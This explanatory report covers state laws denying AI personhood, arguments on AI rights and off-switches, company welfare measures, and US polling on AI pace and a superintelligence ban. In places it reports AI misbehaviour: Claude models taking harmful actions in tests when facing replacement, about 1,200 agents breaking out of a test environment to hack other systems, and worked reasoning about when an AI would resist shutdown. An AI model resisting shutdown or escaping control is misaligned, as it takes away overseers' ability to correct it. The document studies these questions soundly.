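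The state bills often share wording. Idaho's first draft listed environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and North Dakota's original bill a year later began with the same four in the same order. AI Frontiers notes that the Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin bills all use the phrase "non-sentient entities", and the critics' review found near-verbatim text and coordination in many other places. Campaigners also tracked how many states had acted. Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against "Nature Rights"* (2024) welcomed Utah as the fourth state to restrict rights to humans, after Ohio, Florida and Idaho.

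Copying explains a bill's wording better than it explains why legislators vote for it. Most likely, opposition to rights for nature and animals produced the first laws, and then worries about AI companions and accountability, along with some sponsors' religious beliefs, led other legislators to adopt similar text. Public hostility to AI rights probably made the bills safe to support, but there is no evidence that it did more.

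### The case for refusing personhood

The best argument for such laws is in *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), which appeared after the first four laws had passed. The paper considers two ways AI could become a person. Erik Hoel works on theories of consciousness, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood.

On the first route, an AI system would be a natural person, as humans are, with rights that the state must respect. Hoel and Aguirre argue that humans have this status because each is a lasting subject of experiences that can be good or bad. An AI system would therefore need consciousness that is unified, includes real pleasure or pain, and endures over time. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes any consciousness unlikely. Any that did exist would probably be the wrong kind, because frontier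 systems increasingly run as swarms, and it is unclear which part of a swarm would be the person.

The second route is the one companies take, in which a state can give an organization some legal powers because this is useful, without supposing that it feels anything. Hoel and Aguirre point out that Delaware is exploring a form of company run entirely by an AI agent. They argue that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until humans had lost control to what they call a "rights monster". The name echoes the utility monster, an imaginary being in philosophy that benefits so much from every resource that a simple utilitarian would have to give it everything.

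Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, adds the safety argument that a system with good reason to believe it is not conscious would have no moral reason of its own to resist shutdown. Hoel therefore wants developers to choose designs to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply. The extreme case is a giant lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output with almost no computation in between.

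This case supports some of the state laws much better than others. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel does not dismiss artificial consciousness outright, and he calls it inappropriate to rule out personhood merely because a system is made of silicon. He accepts that scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, and notes that one method of combining the theories puts a system's chance of being conscious anywhere from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. The case therefore supports refusing personhood to today's systems, but not Ohio's declaration that AI is nonsentient "for all purposes".

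The existing bans may also not cover the second route, in which an AI agent runs a company. The company would be the legal person, and Idaho's statute expressly protects companies. Hoel and Aguirre's own proposals would do more to block this route. They want a human in control of every AI system, a register of systems, and decisions that a court can read.

### Could an AI person still have an off-switch?

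Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, answer the fear that rights would make a dangerous AI impossible to turn off. They ask what the law should do if somebody builds an AI that deserves personhood. They do not want personhood for current systems, and they do not advocate building systems that would deserve it.

They distinguish an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system but preserves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and current state, so that it can resume later. A kill-switch deletes the system. They assume that an AI person would have a fundamental right to continued existence, much like a human right to life, which deletion would violate. Suspension would only restrict the system's liberty, and the law already restricts human liberty for public safety through quarantine and involuntary commitment. Courts that balance rights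 look for the least restrictive measure that achieves a legitimate aim, so a court could approve suspension if it is enough to protect people.

Due process then determines how a system can be suspended. American courts weigh the private interest at stake, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistaken decision along with the value of extra safeguards. Alexander and Simon imagine a trusted monitoring AI, without personhood, that would suspend a system as soon as it showed predefined signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then hold a hearing, with an agent representing the suspended system, and the decision could be appealed.

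They also argue that rights could make shutdown easier, because a system that expects to wake up has less reason to resist. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system counts deletion as a loss of 100 and a pause as a loss of 2. If it thinks half of all shutdowns are permanent, its expected loss from accepting one is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 2 = 51. If a legal guarantee reduces that chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to 6.9. A system that would lose 20 by resisting would resist in the first case and accept in the second. But a more capable system might lose only 5 by resisting, so it would resist even with the guarantee. The guarantee also fails if the system does not believe it. Hoel's approach is to build systems for which deletion is no loss, which would reduce the 100 to zero. Hoel concedes that such a system might still resist for the sake of others.

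Both papers reject personhood for today's AI, and both are compatible with a ban on building person-like machines. They disagree about whether it would be more dangerous to recognize such a machine as a person or to refuse, if one exists anyway. Alexander and Simon do not argue that a state should recognize it, but they warn that refusing could lead to conflict and even societal breakdown. Hoel and Aguirre expect almost any grant of rights to end with humans losing control.

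An off-switch addresses only part of that concern. AI persons could lawfully acquire property, companies or even votes until humans had little power left, and a procedure for suspending dangerous systems would never apply to them. Alexander and Simon limit personhood to systems with moral capacities such as keeping promises, which might reduce the number of AI persons but would not limit their wealth. Suspension would also not be enough if someone might steal a stored copy and restart it. Deletion might then be necessary, but Alexander and Simon accept that a right to continued existence could make it harder to justify.

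### If opinion or science changes

State laws that deny AI legal personhood are ordinary statutes, and one legislature generally cannot bind the next. The Regulatory Review's claim that every such law closes the question of AI personhood permanently is therefore too strong as a legal matter. Utah could repeal its law with 38 votes in the House, 15 in the Senate and the governor's signature. Repeal would be harder politically. Only 11 representatives and 6 senators voted against the bill in 2024, so repeal would need 27 more votes in the House and 9 more in the Senate, on an issue that few voters are likely to raise.

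How a state denies AI personhood affects how easily it could adapt later. North Dakota's definition leaves the most room for change. Utah's law prevents courts, cities and agencies from taking even small steps, such as granting an AI system a limited, company-like status so that it can be made to carry insurance. Utah's legislature could still protect AI welfare without granting personhood, as states already do for animals through cruelty laws. Ohio's bill would make that harder too, because a law against cruelty to machines makes little sense in a state that officially considers every machine nonsentient. Legislators would first have to vote that a machine might be able to feel, which is a harder vote than changing a definition.

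Supporters of a ban can reply that it is much easier to reverse than recognition of AI personhood. Alexander and Simon argue that a state cannot withdraw recognition from a natural person once it has granted it. A legislature can repeal a mistaken ban in a single session, although repeal would not undo any suffering the ban had allowed.

That reply is a better argument against granting personhood than against having no statute. In a state without one, AI systems still are not persons, and a ban only prevents courts and agencies from changing this before legislators do. Courts have shown little interest in making that change. In cases about animals, as Liebman complains, judges have repeatedly said that the question belongs to the legislature. When an animal-rights group challenged Utah's statute in 2025, the trial court dismissed the case as unsuitable for a court to decide.

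## How companies respond to beliefs about AI feelings

Companies can decide how to treat an AI system without waiting for a court or a legislature. They choose how a chatbot talks about itself when they release it and, when they replace it, what happens to the old model and to the customers who liked it. OpenAI badly misjudged one of those replacements in 2025.

### The GPT-4o protests

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described a question-and-answer session on Reddit in which the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint. Subscribers were also cancelling. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that the company had brought the model back for paying customers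 by August 11.

Users lost different things when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, which drew 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote that the model "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Others had built their work around the model. In a post that appears in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people had built their work around "was a mistake". He also remarked that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

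OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after fifteen days' notice. It had restored the model the year before, but this time it did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". By 2026, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people who were building their own replacements.

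The 0.1% figure probably understates how much GPT-4o mattered to those who could use it. If the figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of the people counted had no access to the model, because they were on the free plan and OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. The figure also dates from five months after the protests, when people who disliked the change had had time to adapt or leave, so it doesn't measure how many were upset in August.

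Customer pressure very probably caused OpenAI to restore the model. The company had just decided to withdraw it, reversed that decision within days, and Altman conceded an embarrassing error. By February the pressure was weaker, because few people still used the model and newer ones could sound more like it.

### Attachment and belief in a mind

This doesn't mean that the protesters thought GPT-4o had moral status, since people also grieve for houses and cars. Two months before the protests, Jang (2025), who then led OpenAI's work on model behavior, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that even users who are certain that AI isn't conscious can become deeply attached to it. In reply, one reader, who signed as Starling, insisted that users like her were not confused about what these relationships were, while another found it insulting to hear the system described as a tool at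 all.

Attachment and belief in moral status lead to different demands. An attached user wants access to the model and may accept a good substitute. Someone who thinks the model's own interests count should object to its deletion even if nobody uses it any more, but might accept its withdrawal from sale if the company kept a copy. The Reddit author mourned what GPT-4o had done for its user, and OpenAI's account of the feedback also concerns work and warmth. This evidence suggests the protest was mainly about attachment, though only a survey of the protesters could show how many also believed the model had a mind.

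*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that people who saw companion chatbots as more conscious and humanlike also had more positive opinions of them, whether or not they used such chatbots. Seeing a mind in a chatbot may make people like it, or people who already like chatbots may be more likely to see a mind in them.

### Anthropic's precautions

Anthropic has adopted several policies partly for the sake of its models. According to Fortune (2025), it hired Kyle Fish in 2024 as its first full-time "AI welfare" researcher, to study whether models could matter morally and what might protect them. In 2025, Fish put the chance of AI consciousness at 15%, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026).

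In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation, calling this "part of our exploratory work on potential model welfare". Claude is supposed to use it only as a last resort, after repeated refusals and attempts to change the subject have failed, and not when someone may be at risk of harm. Goa found no published figures on how often the models end conversations.

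Old models came next. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models when it retires them. It gave four reasons:

- Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model.
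- Researchers still have things to learn from old models.
- "Most speculatively", a model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic described keeping models' weights as a "small and low-cost first step". It did not promise to act on what a model said in its interview. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitments as going beyond anything at other AI companies.

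Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that all paying users will keep access to the model. The model's interview answers also included a request for somewhere to publish "musings and reflections", so staff set up a blog and posted its essays there. Anthropic did not promise to keep other models available, because the cost of serving old models grows with each one it keeps.

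That same month Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and which describes the values and behavior it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic writes that "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" (a being with moral status) and calls the issue "live enough to warrant caution". The newest measure, in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), bans customers from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from November 12. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

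The table sorts the two companies' measures by whom they could help.

| Measure | Helps an attached user? | Helps a model that has interests? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores GPT-4o | Yes | Only by accident |
| OpenAI adds warmth settings to newer models | Partly | No |
| Anthropic lets Claude end abusive chats | No | Perhaps |
| Anthropic keeps old weights | Only if it restores access | Perhaps |
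| Anthropic keeps Opus 3 available | Yes | Perhaps |
| Anthropic bans cruelty to Claude | No | Perhaps |

Most of Anthropic's measures would do nothing for a customer who misses an old model, so a wish to keep such customers cannot explain those measures. Public belief doesn't seem to have caused the program either. Anthropic hired Fish before the GPT-4o protests, and Americans' moral concern for sentient AI was lower in 2026 than in 2021. Anthropic says it acted because of its own uncertainty. Users' attachment to old models did play a part in the retirement policy. Anthropic lists it as a reason, announced the policy three months after the protests, and described Opus 3 as "beloved by many users" when explaining why that model came first.

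Public opinion has not visibly limited the program either. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported a backlash against the cruelty rule within days. The announcement already included the exemptions, so the backlash didn't cause them, although Anthropic may have expected it.

### Two arguments for restraint

Jang said OpenAI separates the question of whether a model is conscious from the question of how conscious it seems to people. She did not think science could resolve the first without clear, falsifiable tests, but social scientists can study the second now. OpenAI would concentrate on the second because it affects users directly. Comșa (2026) defends much the same division of labor for researchers.

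Jang also drew a design rule from it, "warmth without selfhood". ChatGPT may reply "I'm doing well" to a polite question, but OpenAI should not give it an invented past, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself. If a user asks whether it is conscious, it should explain that there is no agreed definition or test of consciousness. Jang admitted that the models often answered "no" instead. In 2026 OpenAI let users turn the warmth up, which fits the rule as long as the warmer model doesn't claim to have feelings.

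Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants a stricter rule. *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (Suleyman, 2025) warns of "Seemingly Conscious AI", which would show all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. Suleyman thought developers could build it within a few years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, apparent motives of its own and claims about its own experience. He expected that some people would then campaign for its rights and that nobody could conclusively prove them wrong. He asked companies never to encourage the idea that their AI is conscious, and to build in moments that break the illusion. Jang thought constant reminders of this sort get "old and distracting".

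By September 2026 Suleyman was attacking Anthropic by name. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) stated flatly that AIs are not conscious and must not become so. He pointed to work suggesting that consciousness may arise only in living things, which have to keep themselves alive. In November, Landymore (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. The two statements are compatible, because a person can think that no AI is conscious and that nobody should build one that is, and still accept that a conscious AI would deserve moral consideration. But the November remark makes his disagreement with Anthropic more about evidence than principle.

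Jang and Suleyman both give public belief as the reason for their policies. Jang began with users who described ChatGPT as "alive". Suleyman began with a belief he expects to spread, and his evidence for the spread was mostly anecdotal, such as the many emails asking consciousness researchers "is my AI conscious?" The share of Americans who think some AI is sentient has stayed near 17%, though a company may reasonably prepare for a change in opinion.

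### Marketing or cheap insurance?

Some critics accuse companies of using model welfare as marketing, since a product that might have a mind sounds more advanced and like better company. Anthropic's post on Opus 3 gives them some evidence. It praises the model's "uncanny understanding" of users and its "depth of care for the world" while explaining why the company remains uncertain about moral status. But measures such as a ban on cruelty to software are risky as advertising, because they have also brought ridicule. *Is AI conscious?* (Elgan, 2026) predicted that Anthropic's leaders would end up chanting in robes before a server rack.

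Critics also say that these measures teach people something false. Harkness (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, makes this criticism of the cruelty rule, and Suleyman makes it of the constitution. Anthropic trains Claude on a text that describes its moral status as uncertain, Claude then expresses that uncertainty, and users take this as a sign that it may be conscious. Suleyman is right that such statements are not evidence of consciousness, but the trained denials he recommends are not evidence against it either. This matters for public opinion because nearly half of respondents in the May 2024 survey gave such statements a lot of weight. A company that trains a model to talk about its inner life one way or the other therefore partly influences the results of such surveys.

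Anthropic can reply that its case doesn't depend on what Claude says. It acknowledges that context can bias interview answers and defends the measures as precautions under uncertainty. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, a group that works on AI welfare, takes a similar view. According to Dataconomy's summary, Schiavo holds that a company can protect users from delusions and consider its models' welfare at the same time, and that treating a model with respect is a simple gesture.

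The strength of this reply depends on which downsides are counted. Suppose a measure has a downside of 2 and would spare a conscious model harm worth 100. At Fish's 15% probability of consciousness, the expected benefit is 15, well above the downside. But if the measure would also do 20 worth of damage by spreading a false belief when the model is not conscious, the expected downside rises to 2 + 0.85 × 20 = 19, which exceeds the benefit. Storing model weights passes this test easily, because hardly anyone notices it. A blog in the voice of a retired model is harder to justify, as is a rule for millions of customers against cruelty to software.

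Suleyman and Anthropic also disagree about safety. Suleyman cites a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, set to maximize a benchmark score, coordinated to break out of their test environment and hack other systems. He argues that agents that also believed they had rights would be even harder to control. Anthropic argues that if some models misbehave when they face permanent replacement, a promise to keep their weights gives them less reason to misbehave.

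*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) bears on this indirectly. It tested five models from different companies in seven settings where they dealt with other AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 generally behaved with the most apparent concern for the other agents and, for example, was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress. The researchers warn that such concern could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with each other, which is close to Suleyman's fear. But Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second, so Anthropic's constitution can't be the only source of the behavior, and the study did not test whether it was a source at all.

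### Competition over human-like design

Even if all three companies agreed that AI should not seem to feel, they would still have to sell it. Suleyman concedes that memory, empathy and autonomy make an assistant useful. *An AI companion for everyone*, a pitch for the Copilot assistant from his own division, Microsoft AI, promises that Copilot will be "in your corner, by your side". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by Fortune, objected to Suleyman's description of seemingly conscious AI as "inevitable" and called it a design choice. They could both be right, since each company can choose whether to make such a product, but if enough customers want it, somebody will probably make it.

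Two reversals suggest that customers punish companies for restraint. PRISM's *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship* compares the return of GPT-4o with an episode in February 2023, when the companion app Replika removed some erotic roleplay features and had to reinstate them after users protested. Customers who left ChatGPT in the 2026 boycott over a Pentagon contract disapproved of its maker's actions, but customers in cases like these might leave a company for doing what its critics had asked.

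This makes the two-company race worse. In the earlier table, a penalty *p* above 2 for racing leads each company to take care, whatever the other does. Suppose "racing" now means building AI that seems to feel, and customers reward it with an extra *b*. Racing against a careful rival then yields 5 + *b* − *p*, so the penalty must exceed 2 + *b* for restraint to be the better choice. If *b* is 3, a penalty of 4, which was enough before, no longer works.

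The size of *b* depends on what customers want. If they want a friendly tone, a company can provide it without suggesting that the AI feels anything, so it loses almost nothing by limiting such claims. It loses a great deal if customers want to be loved back. Few people still chose GPT-4o after OpenAI added warmth settings, which is weak evidence that customers want tone. The evidence is weak because people also tend to stay with the default model, and because the most devoted users may already have moved to an app that specializes in companionship.

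A shared rule could make the decision for the companies. Suleyman wanted industry-wide design principles, "perhaps by law", and a year later he was still calling for collective norms, while Anthropic had moved further from the ones he had in mind. New York and California have passed laws on AI companions that address part of the problem. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, with regular reminders for children. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These duties apply to all competitors, as a rule meant to deal with the race between companies must, but the disclosure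 requirements address the belief that a chatbot is human, rather than the belief that it has feelings. A chatbot could make the required disclosure and still beg the user not to close the window because it was afraid.

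## Polls on the pace of AI and the bill to ban superintelligence

Most Americans think companies are building more capable AI systems too fast. New York's and California's companion laws don't affect that pace, because they govern how a chatbot presents itself. Three national polls covered the pace of AI development in September 2026, when leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was resisting one because he thought China would gain an advantage.

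CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders added that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

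A Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30 gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% or so chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

The share who say "too fast" has barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found nearly the same figure in February, as did YouGov in July.

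| Pollster | 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The other columns changed more. Of the people who gave a view on the pace, 75% said "too fast" in Pew's poll, 71% in YouGov's and 65% in AP-NORC's. Perhaps undecided people mostly pick "about right" when a pollster makes it harder to say they aren't sure. Opinion may also have become slightly less one-sided over the year. Because the three pollsters used different methods, their results can't show which explanation is right, but there is no sign in the table that the September warnings persuaded many more people that AI was moving too fast.

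People who say AI is moving "too fast" can also mean different things. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers and keeping AI under human control each mattered to roughly 8 in 10 adults. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When it asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

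### Stop, slow down or meet a standard

Support for restraint ranges from 30% to 86%, depending on the options the pollster offers. Rutgers' August 2026 survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, falls in the middle.

| Position | Share who chose it | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
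| Develop AI carefully, rather than rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | Balara |
| Companies should slow down, or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | Labow |
| Regulate AI strictly, rather than minimally to promote innovation | 59% | Rutgers |
| Companies should stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

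Support for stopping AI development is low in Quinnipiac's poll partly because respondents could choose slowing it down instead. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a 2023 survey in which 1,099 American adults rated each policy separately, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Government regulation to slow AI development scored 4.90 on average. A ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans scored 4.66, and a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems scored 4.64. Bans were almost as popular as a slowdown when respondents didn't have to choose between them. People who supported a ban also tended to support a slowdown, so campaigners for either policy are largely counting the same people as supporters.

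The 86% support for safety standards is weaker evidence than it looks. The question did mention a downside, but it was vague and fell on companies. Respondents didn't have to accept a later cancer drug or a smaller pension fund. People's usual tendency to agree with survey questions probably added a few points too, although it could hardly turn a minority into 86%.

Mentioning China also seems to change who supports caution. In one Fox News poll, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use was moving too fast. In Balara's poll, also for Fox News, voters chose between caution and staying ahead of countries like China, and those under 30 leaned more toward caution. Older voters may dislike the pace but dislike losing to China even more. Most voters still chose caution. In the AP-NORC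 poll, slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as highly important, far fewer than gave human control that rating.

Polls find the most consistent majority support for independent safety checks. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and its wording may have raised these figures, but Quinnipiac, which has no such interest, got a similar result.

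A consistent majority also wants more government action of some kind. The share of adults who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

People agree less on who should act on AI safety than on whether rules are needed. In Gallup's survey, 97% wanted AI safety to be subject to rules, but only 54% thought the US government should write them. 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set of rules, which suggests that about half the public would accept competitors setting safety rules jointly. Only 16% would let each company write its own (respondents could evidently pick more than one answer). A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 found that 51% favored cooperating with other countries, while 49% preferred that the United States act alone.

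### Risk, trust and moral judgment

Americans who want AI regulated have little trust in those who might do it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. Politicians do little better. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% the Republican Party, a difference well within the margin of error, while 39% trusted neither. A majority, 67%, disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In Fox News' poll on the use of AI, 63% of voters were not confident that the federal government could regulate it properly.

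Bullock and colleagues tested how trust and perceived risk relate to support for restrictions. Age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust and perceived risk raised that to 46%.

Perceived risk mattered most. All else equal, people one standard deviation above average on perceived risk scored about one point higher on the seven-point scale of support for bans. The same increase in trust in AI companies was associated with about a fifth of a point less support for slowing AI down, but with no significant difference in support for bans.

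People with more trust in government were more supportive of both slowdowns and bans, but this result is less solid than it looks because it appeared only after the researchers controlled for trust in companies and in AI itself. These kinds of trust tend to go together, and without the controls, the correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown was about zero (−0.05). Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People can believe that governments have this power and still distrust whoever is in office, which may partly explain why such a distrustful public keeps asking for regulation.

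The survey measured all these attitudes at one point in time, so it can't show that fear causes support for a ban. People who already want a ban may also rate the risks higher. If fear is the cause, companies that want to avoid a ban would gain little by winning trust and much more by making AI seem less dangerous. Company leaders who warn the public about their own technology make it seem more dangerous.

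People object to some uses of AI for reasons besides risk. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) showed 589 American adults 12 items each, drawn at random from a list of 100 ways to use or treat an AI system. Participants marked whether each item was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons received the lowest rating, 1.31.

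The researchers predicted each item's average rating from the share of people who had ticked each quality, using a model fitted to the other 99 items. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between items. A model using only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6%.

Those percentages describe averages, which are much easier to predict than individual ratings. Differences between the items explained only 37% of the variation in individual ratings. People may also tick "dishonest" because they already disapprove of an item. To remove that effect, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who found an item acceptable and people who didn't. After that adjustment, the five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation.

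How much each quality mattered depended on who was using the AI. For personal uses, benefit had the largest effect. For uses by organizations, benefit had no statistically significant effect, while unnaturalness, dishonesty, risk and lost accountability all lowered acceptance. The study covered uses of AI, not the speed of development, so it bears on the polls only indirectly. But if people judge the race between AI companies as they judge organizations' uses of AI, promises of great benefit won't persuade many of them. A promise of accountability might persuade more, and independent safety standards offer something close to that.

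On average, participants also found it acceptable (5.24) for an organization to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing. This result fits the wish for human control in the AP-NORC poll.

Opposition may weaken as people get used to AI, since Eriksson and colleagues found that more experienced users were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22). But in Rutgers' August 2026 survey, daily users were almost as worried about AI (48%) as Americans overall (50%), and the share of Americans who were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

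### Britain, the European Union and China

Few polls ask people in several countries the same question about the pace of AI. The closest comparable measure is a 2024 Ipsos question on whether AI products and services bring more benefits than drawbacks. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China agreed that they do, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. In Britain, agreement had risen by eight percentage points since 2022.

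The gap with China is too large for question wording to explain, but the samples may account for some of it. Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in China tend to be city dwellers with more education and income than average. A person can also like AI products and still want companies to develop them more slowly, as many Americans evidently do. The figures suggest that the Chinese government faces less public pressure to slow down than the American government does, but they don't show that Chinese people would oppose safety rules.

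More recent British polling shows less optimism about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about the technology.

In the European Union, the question of whether to regulate AI has partly become whether existing rules are good enough. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's plans adequate, and on their politics. A German who opposes further rules may be satisfied with those being prepared, while an American who opposes further rules may want none at all.

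Lundgren and Tallberg avoided some of these problems in their seven-country experiment, but they didn't ask how fast AI should advance or whether it should be banned.

### From a statement to a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

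The second condition is unusual because it would give public opinion a veto. The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, and the result would depend heavily on the method. On a question like Quinnipiac's, which includes slowing down as an alternative to stopping, 70% of Americans already don't choose to stop. On questions that offer only a pause, the public looks far more reluctant to go ahead.

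The institute's own poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), was of the second kind. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported a pause until advanced AI is proven safe. These shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both.

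Another advocacy group, Demand Progress, had commissioned a poll a few weeks earlier. That poll, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), found that 63% of respondents believed people could use AI in dangerous ways within a few years. The question gave biological weapons, nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples, which made it harder to answer "no".

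Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

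The bill has not become law, and it had little chance in a Congress where Republicans controlled both chambers and a Republican president opposed slowing AI down. Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Casar is a Democrat. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

Reason objected in its headline that the bill's definitions would cover AI that already exists. Any such law has this difficulty. A ban on superintelligence alone would not apply until someone had built it, and by then it might be too late to enforce. Legislators therefore have to ban systems that show earlier warning signs. But the earlier the warning sign, the more likely it is that a current product already shows it, and the company selling that product would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect.

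Supporters can reply that the bill is partly meant to affect what companies now build, since a pause on advanced AI would do little if it left all of that work untouched. This position is consistent, but supporters who take it can no longer claim that the bill concerns only a hypothetical future machine.

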